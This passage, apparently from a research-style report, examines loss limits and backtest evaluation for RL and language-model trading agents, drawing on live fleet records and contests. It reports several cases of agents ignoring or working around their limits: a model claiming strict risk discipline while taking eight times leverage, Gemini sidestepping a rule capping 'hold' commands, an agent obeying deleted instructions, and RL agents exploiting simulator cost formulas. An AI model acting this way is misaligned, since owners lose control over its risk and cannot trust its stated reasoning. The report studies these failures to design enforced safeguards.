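Charging the full loss corrects this error, but ending the episode at a breach can still give the agent an incentive to breach the limit. Suppose the reward includes a daily drawdown penalty worth $5,000 at a 14% drawdown, and 100 days remain. Breaching the limit costs $100,000 and avoids up to $500,000 in penalties. The developer can remove this incentive by letting the episode run to its scheduled end with the account in cash and the penalties still in force. The agent then also forgoes any profits it could have earned in the remaining days. A large fixed penalty for a breach is cruder and can make the agent too cautious at drawdowns where it should still trade.

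Gradual scaling makes the gamble much smaller. At a 14% drawdown, a multiplier of 6⅔ allows a position of $670,000, which would have to fall 90% to lose $600,000. Before approving an agent, the owner can also run it on the same market data at drawdowns of 5, 10 and 14%. If the positions it proposes grow as the limit approaches, its training probably rewarded gambling. A prompted language-model agent won't learn this habit from a reward, but it may also react badly to a forced sale that its instructions don't explain.

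### When many accounts sell together

A rule that protects one account can do harm when many accounts follow it. Under the scaling rule, an account with multiplier b sells a fraction (b − 1)x of its position after a fall of x. With a multiplier of 6⅔, the $10 million account sells $2.8 million after a 5% fall from the high. Ten thousand such accounts would sell $28 billion, and those sales would push prices down further. If every 1% fall causes enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5%, an initial 1% fall grows to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, or 2% in total. Kohli writes the total as the initial fall divided by 1 − κ, where κ is the further fall per unit of price decline, 0.5 here.

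Portfolio insurance followed rules of this kind in October 1987. According to Kohli, institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares using formulas that required selling as prices fell, and a handful of them accounted for a large share of the selling. The US market fell by more than 20% on 19 October. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the formulas caused.

In August 2007, hedge funds that traded shares by quantitative rules suffered record losses, although most were hedged against movements in the overall market. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, argue that one or more large portfolios had to sell quickly, possibly because of a margin call or a decision to reduce risk. Other funds held similar positions, so they lost money too and came under pressure to sell. In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) use simulations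 to date a small sell-off to 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one to the morning of 6 August. Market makers temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August. The strategies rebounded on 10 August, but funds that had already sold missed the recovery.

Central banks now worry that AI agents could recreate this pattern. Kohli lists the International Monetary Fund among the bodies that identified herding or concentration as a danger in 2024. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* summarises the Bank's 2025 argument that firms using similar models and data are more likely to take similar positions and so amplify shocks. The Bank also acknowledged that AI could reduce herding through better risk management and more personalised strategies. In June 2026, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could react in unison and raised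 the possibility of new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr voiced a similar concern in November about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*).

These are warnings about the future. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes little evidence that firms use advanced AI in core trading, partly because they find such systems too hard to interpret and predict. The Bank's November assessment still describes the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey that the article cites, 22% of responding financial firms had deployed agents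 with conditional autonomy and 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. The Bank is studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements, in a project called Logos. (The next section covers herding in a live fleet of language-model agents.)

Kohli's simulation of 20 US shares suggests that the loss limits matter more than the shared models. Half the agents have a volatility target, and 30% follow the drawdown rule described above. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trades lowered the index by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Spreading clients across more AI providers did not reduce this figure, because differences of opinion mainly moved money between shares, whereas the automatic limits made agents sell everything at once. Using more providers did help when one provider's model was wrong. The simulated agents follow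 simple equations and are neither RL policies nor real language models, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

Defenders of loss limits reply that an account that cuts early is less likely to face forced liquidation later. Suppose the lender to the account with $30 million of positions on $10 million of capital requires capital worth at least 25% of the positions. After an 11% price fall, capital falls to $6.7 million and the lender can sell the remaining $26.7 million of positions at once. With a multiplier of 20 and a steady decline, the agent would have cut its positions by nearly two thirds by the time prices were down 5%. It eventually sells just as much, but spreads the sales over the decline.

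Whether spreading the sales helps depends on the speed of the fall. Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In 2008 and 2022, the final low was no deeper than without them, because they sold early and bought back as volatility eased. In the much faster crash of 2020, they deepened the drawdown from 39.7% to 48.3%. In a real example from early 2026, some hedge funds unwound similar positions in UK government bonds after war broke out in the Middle East. According to the Bank of England's March record, their net borrowing against such bonds fell by £19 billion, or 21%. Their selling amplified the rise in yields, but the market absorbed it.

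An owner can make an agent's selling less disruptive by basing the agent's loss limits on how quickly it can sell its position. If $20 million of a stock trades each day and the agent limits its sales to 10% of that volume, it needs five days to sell a $10 million position. If the price falls 2% a day in the meantime, the sale costs about $600,000, or 6% of the account. To stay within a 15% limit, the agent must therefore start selling at a drawdown of 9%. With a smaller position, it could wait longer.

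Gradual selling and staggered triggers address the problem of many accounts acting at once. Kohli combined different thresholds for different clients, sales spread over several days, and a cap on the agents' share of trading volume. The combination cut the tail measure by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. Varying the thresholds helped most with volatility targets, while spreading the sales helped most with drawdown cuts.

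A single owner still has a reason to sell before everyone else does, and the Bank of England warned in its March record that firms' private incentives may not reflect the cost of sharper market moves. That conflict is weaker inside a firm. If ten of its agents hold the same shares, the firm pays for the price impact of their combined selling, so it has an incentive to set their triggers at different points between 7% and 11% instead of all at 9%.

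## Limits stated in instructions and limits enforced in code: live trading records

An owner can write "never borrow more than the account is worth" into an agent's instructions, or write code that rejects any order that would exceed that limit. The instruction is quicker to write, but it limits losses only if the agent follows it. Most evidence from live trading comes from prompted language-model agents, which had no RL training on trading, so only the findings about the order software around the agent carry over to RL policies.

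### Two fleets built by one laboratory

DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that builds trading agents, has published an unusually large record of how its agents behave. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets that the group built and ran.

The first fleet traded for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 vaults (accounts with one agent each), and the agents traded real ether for 12 memecoins, which are volatile cryptocurrencies based on jokes. Each swap cost 2.3%. Only 16.2% of the vaults finished in profit.

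The second fleet started in June 2026. Its agents trade perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price, never expire and let the trader use high leverage. By mid-August, about 100 agents were active at a time. Most had paper accounts, which start with an imaginary $10,000 and trade at live prices, but six users also traded real money. By 26 July the fleet had lost $217,000, counting fees at a uniform rate.

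In both fleets, the owner sets five sliders, including risk tolerance and trading frequency, and writes a strategy in plain text, which can conflict with the sliders. In the first fleet, the sliders took precedence. With the activity slider at its lowest, agents traded at 3.95% of their decisions if the owner insisted on trading in the text, and at 1.51% if the owner did not. In the second fleet, agents routinely followed the text over the frequency slider. Barton and colleagues conclude that the builder must choose which takes precedence, because users treat a slider as a commitment.

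### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions from the second fleet into six equal groups by the market's volatility over the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5 in every group. At that leverage, a $5,000 position needs $1,000 of the owner's money as collateral, and a 20% price move against the position uses up all of it. The exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) the position shortly before that point. The fourth column below compares the 20% move with the volatility of a typical day in each group.

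| Volatility group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | 20% move, in daily standard deviations | Ended in liquidation | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 | 13 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | 5.8 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 | 2.3 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

The agents would have had to cut their leverage from 5 to about 0.9 to give the most volatile group the same margin of safety as the least volatile. Code can set leverage this way for every order by dividing a constant by recent volatility, and Barton and colleagues recommend building that calculation into the tool the agents use to trade.

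Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the gross loss. Of the 205, 128 came from agents that followed momentum strategies (buying what has recently risen) with the frequency slider at its maximum. Agents with that combination held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of those ended in liquidation. None of the 411 momentum positions with a lower frequency setting did. A check on the owner's settings before the agent starts could block such combinations, although DXRG identified this one only after the losses.

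The paper-trading accounts run on a simulated exchange that liquidates positions about twice as late as the real one would. With real money, the same trades would have produced earlier and larger liquidation losses.

### Asking the agent to work out the danger

DXRG also tried to control risk through the prompt. The prompt required the model to calculate and state how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position. Agents stated the distance in 45% of entries, but they chose the same position sizes as when they did not. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often (5.8% compared with 1.2%).

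The records do not show that the calculation caused the liquidations, because DXRG did not randomly assign which agents made it. Barton and colleagues think agents stated the distance mainly when they intended to trade aggressively. The firmer finding is that knowing the distance did not lead agents to make smaller trades.

Other instructions in the same fleet did work. When an owner's strategy text named a level of leverage, the agent's leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Each step of the risk slider added about 0.4 to leverage. In the first fleet, owners who gave concrete, numerical instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as the median, though they may also have been better traders.

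Deleting an instruction may not stop an agent from following it. One agent ran 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that its owner had deleted, and it still cited that text three weeks later. A new limit in the order-checking code applies to the next order, regardless of what remains in the agent's memory.

The only result that Barton and colleagues regard as cleanly causal concerns which assets the agents could see. The software displayed the three assets that had risen most. Agents picked the third 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which they were not shown, although the two were in a similar market state. An owner can therefore make an agent less likely to trade an asset by hiding it, but only an order check can prevent the trade.

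### A stop attached to every position

The best-measured improvement was a bracket, a pair of orders that closes the position automatically if the price moves 2% against it or 4% in its favour. Compared with the agents' own exits, the bracket added an average of 39 basis points per position (a basis point is 0.01%), with a 95% interval of 21 to 57. About 60% of the gain came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Excluding those positions, the bracket still added an average of 17 basis points, because the agents also often failed to keep profits. Within a day of opening, 43% of positions reached a gain of at least 3%, but nearly half of those closed at a loss.

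The bracket reduced losses without making the fleet profitable. Of 16 exit policies that DXRG tested, 11 were measurably better than the agents' own exits, but even the best lost 9.5 basis points per position, close to the 11 basis points an agent paid in fees to open and close one. A stop cannot make trades profitable if they have no edge. The results also somewhat overstate performance, because the paper accounts fill every order at the current price, whereas a real stop in a falling market often sells for less.

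A stop also has to reach the exchange. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 newly opened positions had no protective order because the account had reached a quota on such orders and the software did not retry. The agents had stated exit plans for most of their trades, but nothing would carry them out. Barton and colleagues recommend an "atomic" order, which opens the position and places its stop together or does neither. If an exchange does not offer atomic orders, the gateway can wait for confirmation of the stop and close the position if none arrives within a few seconds. The fault was in the order software, so an RL agent needs the same protection.

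DXRG also tested a check that uses a small language model to read each order and flag the riskiest 10%. It caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, while a check based on ordinary numerical data caught 57. Eight out of nine flags were false alarms, so the check is better suited to issuing warnings than to blocking orders outright. Barton and colleagues call this result provisional.

DXRG has an interest in these conclusions because it builds the software around the models, and its main finding is that this software affects behaviour more than the model's reasoning does. However, it also reports that its fleet lost money and that it retracted three of its earlier findings. The evidence is also narrow. The first fleet used a single model, 86 of the 91 agents active in the second fleet on 22 July used another, and each fleet traded on one venue.

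### A backtest in which instructions worked

The results of a benchmark published in November 2026 are more favorable to instructions. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, backtested agents on three periods of the US stock market, from 2020, 2022 and 2026, and showed them each headline only after its publication time. The agents did no live trading. In 91 runs of six models, no agent showed significant skill at picking stocks.

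In the test of instructions, the model GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine stocks and index funds with and without an extra rule in its prompt. Each rule had six pairs of runs. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Rule in the prompt | Share of account in stocks | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 30% cash when the market looks uncertain or risky | −30.3 | −9.4 |
| Always hold 30% cash | −36.7 | −12.7 |
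| Always hold 50% cash | −49.6 | −18.4 |
| Sell a stock that falls 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 | −5.0 |
| Hold at most 25% in one stock | −7.6 | −3.0 |

The three cash rules reduced both measures, and the reductions are unlikely to be due to chance. The change in drawdown under the last two rules could be luck. No rule measurably changed the return over the three periods combined. Always holding 30% cash raised the return by 11.9 points in the falling market of 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, when prices crashed and then recovered. The instructions worked by making the agent invest less, and none of them improved its choice of stocks.

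Setting the amount of cash in advance at least keeps the agent from choosing it during a crash. In the main runs, which had no such rule, the agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

### How both results can hold

DXRG asked its agents to calculate their distance from liquidation. An agent can do this correctly and still trade at five times leverage, because nothing in the request ties the answer to the size of the position. Wang's instruction to hold 30% cash leaves much less to interpret. DXRG also found that agents followed a leverage level when the prompt named one, which fits this explanation. An owner who relies on a prompt should therefore state the permitted position as a number.

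The agents also worked under different conditions. Wang's agents made one decision a week, mostly in accounts that could not borrow. In a separate test, three models could borrow up to the value of their accounts, but none did. DXRG's agents made decisions as often as every 15 minutes and could use leverage on every trade.

An instruction that works well on average can still fail often if the agent makes many decisions. An agent that obeyed a position cap in 99% of its decisions would break it about once every two years if it decided weekly, but about once a day if it decided every 15 minutes. A single oversized position may be enough to breach the drawdown limit. Wang reports average holdings, which such lapses would hardly change.

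Neither study gave some agents a limit in the prompt and others the same limit in code, so they don't show how much enforcement in code adds. The argument for code is that a correctly written order check stops every order that breaks the rule. Stating limits in the prompt is still useful because an agent told its limits can plan within them and will have fewer orders rejected. Some limits, such as avoiding companies with doubtful accounts, are also hard to express in code. Wang recommends setting exposure limits in both the prompt and the account.

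### Alpha Arena's real-money rounds

The startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models had no special training for the task. The prompt gave guidance on position sizes and required a stop-loss and a profit target for each trade, but each model chose its own size and leverage.

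A trade described by Nof1 shows how much risk the model could still take. Claude's account was worth $10,259 and already held a $12,387 position when the model bought about $67,000 of Bitcoin futures, raising its total exposure to nearly eight times the account. The model wrote in its reasoning that "strict adherence to predefined risk thresholds" was paramount. Its stop was 1.5% below the price, which would normally have limited the loss to about $1,000, but a sudden 5% fall past the stop would have cost a third of the account. The price rose instead, and the position closed automatically at its profit target. A leverage cap in the order code would have blocked or shrunk the trade regardless of the model's reasoning.

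Four of the six models lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from a post by Nof1's founder, but the losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* imply different balances for the four losing models.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, Protos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
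| DeepSeek | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

By either count, all six accounts would have breached a 15% drawdown limit, including the two that made money. Protos reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October, so they then fell by about 39% and 48%. If code had closed each of the four losing accounts at $8,500, they would have kept $34,000 in total, rather than the less than $20,000 that ForkLog's figures show. The same limit might also have stopped Qwen before it made its profit, but the published balances are not enough to tell.

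Nof1 also found that small changes in wording affected the models' behaviour. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made it inconsistent. In one test version, a rule allowed at most three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the cap, issued a command to update its trading plan, and then went back to holding. Because the rule restricted only a type of command, the model could use another with the same effect. A limit on the resulting position is much harder to get around in this way.

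In a later round, eight models traded US technology stocks in four two-week contests, again with $10,000 each per contest. According to a Bloomberg article reprinted by ThinkAdvisor, they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. The models were told to trade defensively in one contest and encouraged to use high leverage in another. The article gives only combined results, so readers can't compare these two contests to see whether the instructions made a difference.

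### What short contests cannot show

The University of Hong Kong ran a longer test in 2026, mainly in currencies. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that ten models each started with $100,000 and traded for six weeks at live prices. Their results ranged from a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss. It is unclear from the release whether the money was real, and both Qwen and Kimi are named as the strongest performer. All the models had the same leverage settings and no prescribed strategy. DeepSeek and Gemini used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns, while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small. Models evidently differ in how much risk they take by default, so switching models may also change the level of risk unless that level is set in code.

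The rankings are much less informative. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the test's length in years, which is about 3 for a six-week test and 5 for a two-week one. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 for an agent trading Tesla shares in a two-month simulation. Holding the shares gave 6.00 and a higher total return, because Tesla rose 47% in that period. Even in Wang's much longer backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

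Short contests are even weaker evidence that an agent is safe, because an agent with a 25% chance of breaching its drawdown limit in a year has only about a 1% chance of doing so in two weeks. Including more agents adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all trade in the same market. Barton and colleagues found that treating each position as independent evidence made their margins of error about 2.5 times too small.

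### Limits missing from published designs

Many developers start from published designs, which rarely include enforced limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for language-model trading agents. Seven of them have released code, and none of those seven enforces a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the model.

In TradingAgents, the most widely used of these designs, the stop-loss is a number that the model writes in its report. FinAgent's code contains a stop-loss strategy that the program never runs. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent for managing risk, but its released code includes neither. All three are research prototypes that can't send orders to a broker, so anyone who connects one to a real account has to add the limits too. They also can't rely on the model to react quickly, because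 TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to reach a decision.

Wang and Saxena also simulated enforced limits in a market with 400 agents, using the recorded responses of three language models. A wave of selling lowered the price by 9.2% without the agents and by 17.3% with agents based on DeepSeek. Code that barred an agent from trading once it had lost 3% brought the fall back to 9.2%. Code that instead sold the agent's shares at the same 3% loss made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales triggered the next.

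They conclude that a loss limit should stop an agent from trading without selling what it holds. That advice suits their simulation, in which the market is thin and the price returns to a fixed value after each shock. They also tested a lasting 8% fall in the share's true value, and halting still worked better than leaving the agents uncontrolled. But a halted agent still loses money if the shares it holds keep falling. A small account in a heavily traded market can sell with little effect on the price, so its owner has more reason to enforce a loss limit that also sells the shares. A firm whose agents hold a large share of a thinly traded stock should halt them first and let a person decide how quickly to sell.

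## Judging a backtest before trusting it

Loss limits cap what an agent can lose, but the owner still has to decide whether the agent is worth running, usually from a backtest. Even a good backtest with a small drawdown is weak evidence, mainly because the developer has usually picked it from many backtests.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a developer tests N independent strategies, none with any skill, and reports the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, estimate how good it will look:

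expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718N))] / √years

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 100 strategies, the two z values are 2.33 and 2.68, so the bracket is about 2.5. The expected best Sharpe ratio is 2.5 on one year of data and 1.1 on five years, even though every strategy's true ratio is zero. With five years of data, 45 strategies are enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck.

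Holding back part of the data for a final test helps only if the developer uses it once. If the developer runs all 100 strategies on the held-back year and reports the best, the expected ratio is again 2.5.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this calculation into a test. The analyst counts the trials, measures the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, and multiplies it by the bracket above. The result, SR₀, is the ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce. The test then gives the probability that the winner's true ratio exceeds it:

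DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²) )

Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability, T is the number of returns, and both Sharpe ratios are per period, not per year. The denominator grows when returns have fat tails or negative skew, so an agent with small gains and rare large losses needs a higher Sharpe ratio to pass.

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) applied the test to 100 trading strategies for US shares that a language model composed. The strategies were fixed rules, not RL policies, but the test uses only their returns. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021. After 102 recorded trials, SR₀ was 1.21 per year. The gap of 0.48, multiplied by the square root of five years, is 1.07 standard errors, which gives a probability of 86%, below the usual 95%. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy had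 a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and returned 4.7%, compared with 40.8% from holding the shares.

Many trials on a short test period make the bar, SR₀, almost impossible to clear. For example, *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 545 trials and 139 test days, which put SR₀ at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year.

A developer can also lower the threshold SR₀ by adding pointless trials. Suppose 50 trials have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts SR₀ at 1.14. Adding 50 near-copies of an average strategy doubles the count but cuts the standard deviation to 0.35, so SR₀ falls to 0.89. Gençay (2026) describes this effect in *Can a search hold its own bar?* and proposes setting a minimum standard deviation before the search begins.

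### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another test checks whether the best candidate on one part of the data stays good on the rest. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure for this. The analyst cuts the returns of every candidate into an even number of equal blocks, picks the best candidate on half of the blocks, and ranks it against the others on the other half. The analyst repeats this for every possible choice of half. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen candidate ranks in the bottom half. Picking at random would give 50%.

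For example, suppose a developer trains four agents and tests them over four quarters.

| Agent | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% | −2% | 3% | 8% |
| 2 | 0% | 6% | −1% | −3% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | −2% | −3% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

Agent 1 has the highest sum, so the developer would report it. There are six ways to choose two quarters out of four.

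| Quarters used to choose | Winner | Quarters used to test | Winner's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Agent 1 | 3 and 4 | Third |
| 1 and 3 | Agent 1 | 2 and 4 | First |
| 1 and 4 | Agent 1 | 2 and 3 | Last |
| 2 and 3 | Agent 2 | 1 and 4 | Last |
| 2 and 4 | Agent 1 | 1 and 3 | First |
| 3 and 4 | Agent 4 | 1 and 2 | Last |

The winner lands in the bottom half in four of the six cases, so the probability of overfitting is 67%. Real tests need more blocks. Bailey and colleagues suggest 16, which can be split in half in 12,870 ways. They would normally reject a strategy if the probability of overfitting exceeds 5%. An analyst who ranks candidates by drawdown must keep the blocks in date order, because drawdown depends on the sequence of returns.

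The test measures how a strategy ranks against the other candidates, not whether it makes money. In Gençay's search, the probability of overfitting on the 2017–2021 data was 1%, because the strategy that won on one half of the blocks almost always ranked among the top half of candidates on the remaining blocks. Most of the other candidates were losing money, so a strategy could rank high without a lasting profit.

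### Why reinforcement learning multiplies the trials

Many of an RL developer's choices create new candidates. The typical reward that Hoque and colleagues describe has four weights. Fixing the weight on return and trying three values for each of the others gives 27 rewards. Three network sizes, five seeds and ten stopping points for training bring the total to 4,050 candidates. If they were independent and worthless, the best would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 3.6 on one year of data, or 1.6 on five.

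Many of these candidates will trade alike, which lowers the ratio a strategy must beat. In Gençay's language-model searches, 100 trials amounted to six to eight independent streams of returns. The best of seven independent, worthless strategies would have an expected ratio of about 1.4 over one year. A cautious reviewer should still use the full number of candidates unless the developer can show how much they overlap.

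The random seed used in training can alone determine whether an agent appears to perform very well or very badly. In *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, Djomo Goïmba (2026) trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, to divide an account among the shares of five large US technology-oriented companies. The five training runs differed only in their seed. Training used data from January 2018 to July 2024, and the test covered the 412 trading days to March 2026. All strategies incurred trading costs of 0.1%.

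| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, best seed | 132.6% | 1.78 | 29.0% |
| PPO, worst seed | −11.4% | −0.16 | 28.6% |
| PPO, average of five seeds | 48.2% | 0.79 | 30.1% |
| Equal weights, rebalanced daily | 33.6% | 0.83 | 26.5% |
| Equal weights, then held | 36.1% | 0.81 | 26.5% |
| Momentum | 41.5% | 0.94 | 24.8% |
| Minimum variance | 52.3% | 0.91 | 19.3% |

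A developer who reported only the best seed would appear to have beaten all four simple strategies by a wide margin. On average, though, the agents had a lower Sharpe ratio and a deeper drawdown than any of the four. The minimum-variance row is doubtful, but the spread between seeds does not depend on it. According to the study, the minimum-variance portfolio's largest position averaged 20.2%, so it was almost the same as the equal-weight portfolio and could hardly have earned 19 percentage points more.

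Running more seeds would give a better estimate of the average agent's performance, but only for this test period. All the seeds share the same market luck, which gives a Sharpe ratio from 412 days a standard error of about 0.8. The owner can avoid choosing a seed by trading the average of the five agents' positions. The developer then has to backtest that combination, because its drawdown will differ from the average drawdown of the five.

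An RL trading agent can pass a test for overfitting and still lose heavily. In an early study of the problem, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried 50 of 2,700 possible combinations of training settings for each of three RL algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC. They trained the agents on three months of data for ten cryptocurrencies and rejected any whose probability of overfitting was 10% or more. The PPO agent passed at 8.0% but lost 35.0% in the two-month test period, during which the market crashed twice. The TD3 agent passed at 9.6% but lost 59.1%, about as much as the SAC agent, which failed at 21.3% and lost 59.5%.

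Gort and colleagues concluded that less overfitted agents perform better. But another PPO agent, chosen by ordinary cross-validation, had the lowest probability of overfitting, 7.9%, and lost 55.5%, more than the 47.8% lost by holding equal amounts of the ten currencies. The test may help to reject bad agents, but passing it did not make an agent safe.

### Errors that statistics cannot catch

Tests for overfitting are reliable only if the backtest calculated each return correctly. Gençay gave a strategy the next day's return as an input. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the design data and 51.5 on the held-out data, and it passed the deflation test with a probability of 100%. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal this error because that data contains the same leak.

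Real leaks are smaller and harder to notice. Gort and colleagues made their agents sell everything when a volatility index passed 90.1. They set that threshold using the index's average during the two crashes in the test period, so the rule was based on data from the crashes it was supposed to handle.

News timestamps often leak future information into a backtest. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a company's shares after good news and sells them short after bad. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade, because it traded at the closing price on news published that evening. With correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The choice of shares can also leak future information. The benchmark's 56 companies, all large today, returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for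 an S&P 500 fund, partly because a list drawn up later favours companies that did well.

A developer can test whether a backtest leaks future data by replacing all data after a chosen date with random values and running the backtest again. If anything the agent observes up to that date changes, there is a leak. Wang's version of this test caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen dates were days on which the agent made a decision. With fixed dates, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

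Language models may also remember the test period. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for dates after its training data ended. An RL agent trained from scratch has no such memory, but remembered outcomes can still affect it indirectly if a language model scores the news it observes. Hiding company names and dates reduces recall. Testing only on data from after the language model's training cutoff is safer, but it leaves a short test period.

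Trading costs matter most for agents that trade often. Djomo Goïmba's PPO agents turned over 30% of the account per day, or about 77 times its value per year. At a cost of 0.1% of the value traded, that takes 7.7% of the account annually, and doubling the rate would take another 7.7%. The equal-weight portfolio turned over its value only 1.3 times a year, so the same doubling would take only about another 0.13%. Many published tests can't be checked this way. Of the 80 tests of language-model agents that Xia and colleagues examined, only 47 reported explicit trading costs.

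Historical prices also do not react to the agent's orders, so a backtest can fill a huge order at the same price as a small one. Charging each simulated order for its market impact partly corrects this. Wang's formula estimates that cost by multiplying the stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume. For a stock with 2% volatility and $200 million of daily trading, a $2 million order costs 0.2%, or $4,000. An $8 million order is four times as large but costs eight times as much, $32,000.

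An RL agent can learn to exploit such a formula. If the simulator charges each order separately, splitting the $2 million into 40 orders of $50,000 cuts the total charge from $4,000 to about $630. The real market would respond to the combined buying, so most of the saving would disappear in live trading. Charging for the day's total prevents this, but the agent may learn to exploit other flaws, such as limit orders that always fill or a wrong price in the data that lets it buy a $50 share for $5.

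One check that can expose these exploits is to train the agent on artificial prices that follow a random walk with no trend. No strategy can profit from them on average, so a consistent profit means the simulator has an error. Another check is to run the finished policy in a second, independently written backtesting program. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs, even if it passes every correction for multiple trials. A large difference should be explained before anyone trusts either figure.

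### One history, one drawdown

The five agents in the seed study had similar drawdowns, from 28.6% to 32.5%, although their returns varied by 144 percentage points. They all traded the same shares through the same market falls, so the similarity is little evidence of how large their drawdowns would be in the next fall. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on four months of US share prices from 2025. The models' maximum drawdowns were between 11.2% and 14.9%, compared with 15.2% for holding the shares, and the paper concludes that such agents can manage downside risk effectively. The models started in cash, so some of the difference may come from holding fewer shares, and one short period cannot show whether the difference would recur.

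The maximum drawdown in a backtest is only one of many that the agent could have experienced. Block resampling, the bootstrap method used earlier to set the drawdown limit, estimates their range. For example, if an account gains 8%, loses 6%, gains 9% and loses 7% in successive quarters, moving steadily within each, its maximum drawdown is 7%, because each loss follows a new high. Resampling builds artificial years by drawing four quarters at random from these four, allowing repeats. The maximum drawdown in each artificial year depends on how many losing quarters fall in a row.

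| Longest run of losing quarters | Share of artificial years | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0% |
| One | 44% | 6–7% |
| Two | 31% | 12–14% |
| Three | 13% | 17–20% |
| Four | 6% | 22–25% |

Half of the artificial years have a drawdown well above the 7% in the backtest, and nearly one in five would breach a 15% limit. A real analysis would use daily returns and report both the median drawdown and the drawdown exceeded in one out of ten histories. The right block length is uncertain, so the analyst should try several.

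Resampling the account's returns assumes that the agent would have made the same trades after a different past. That assumption is wrong for an agent that observes its drawdown or whose positions shrink as losses grow. In those cases the developer has to resample the market data in blocks, taking the same dates for every asset, and run the agent and its limits on each artificial history. Indicators computed over several weeks will mix unrelated periods where two blocks meet, which is a reason to use long blocks.

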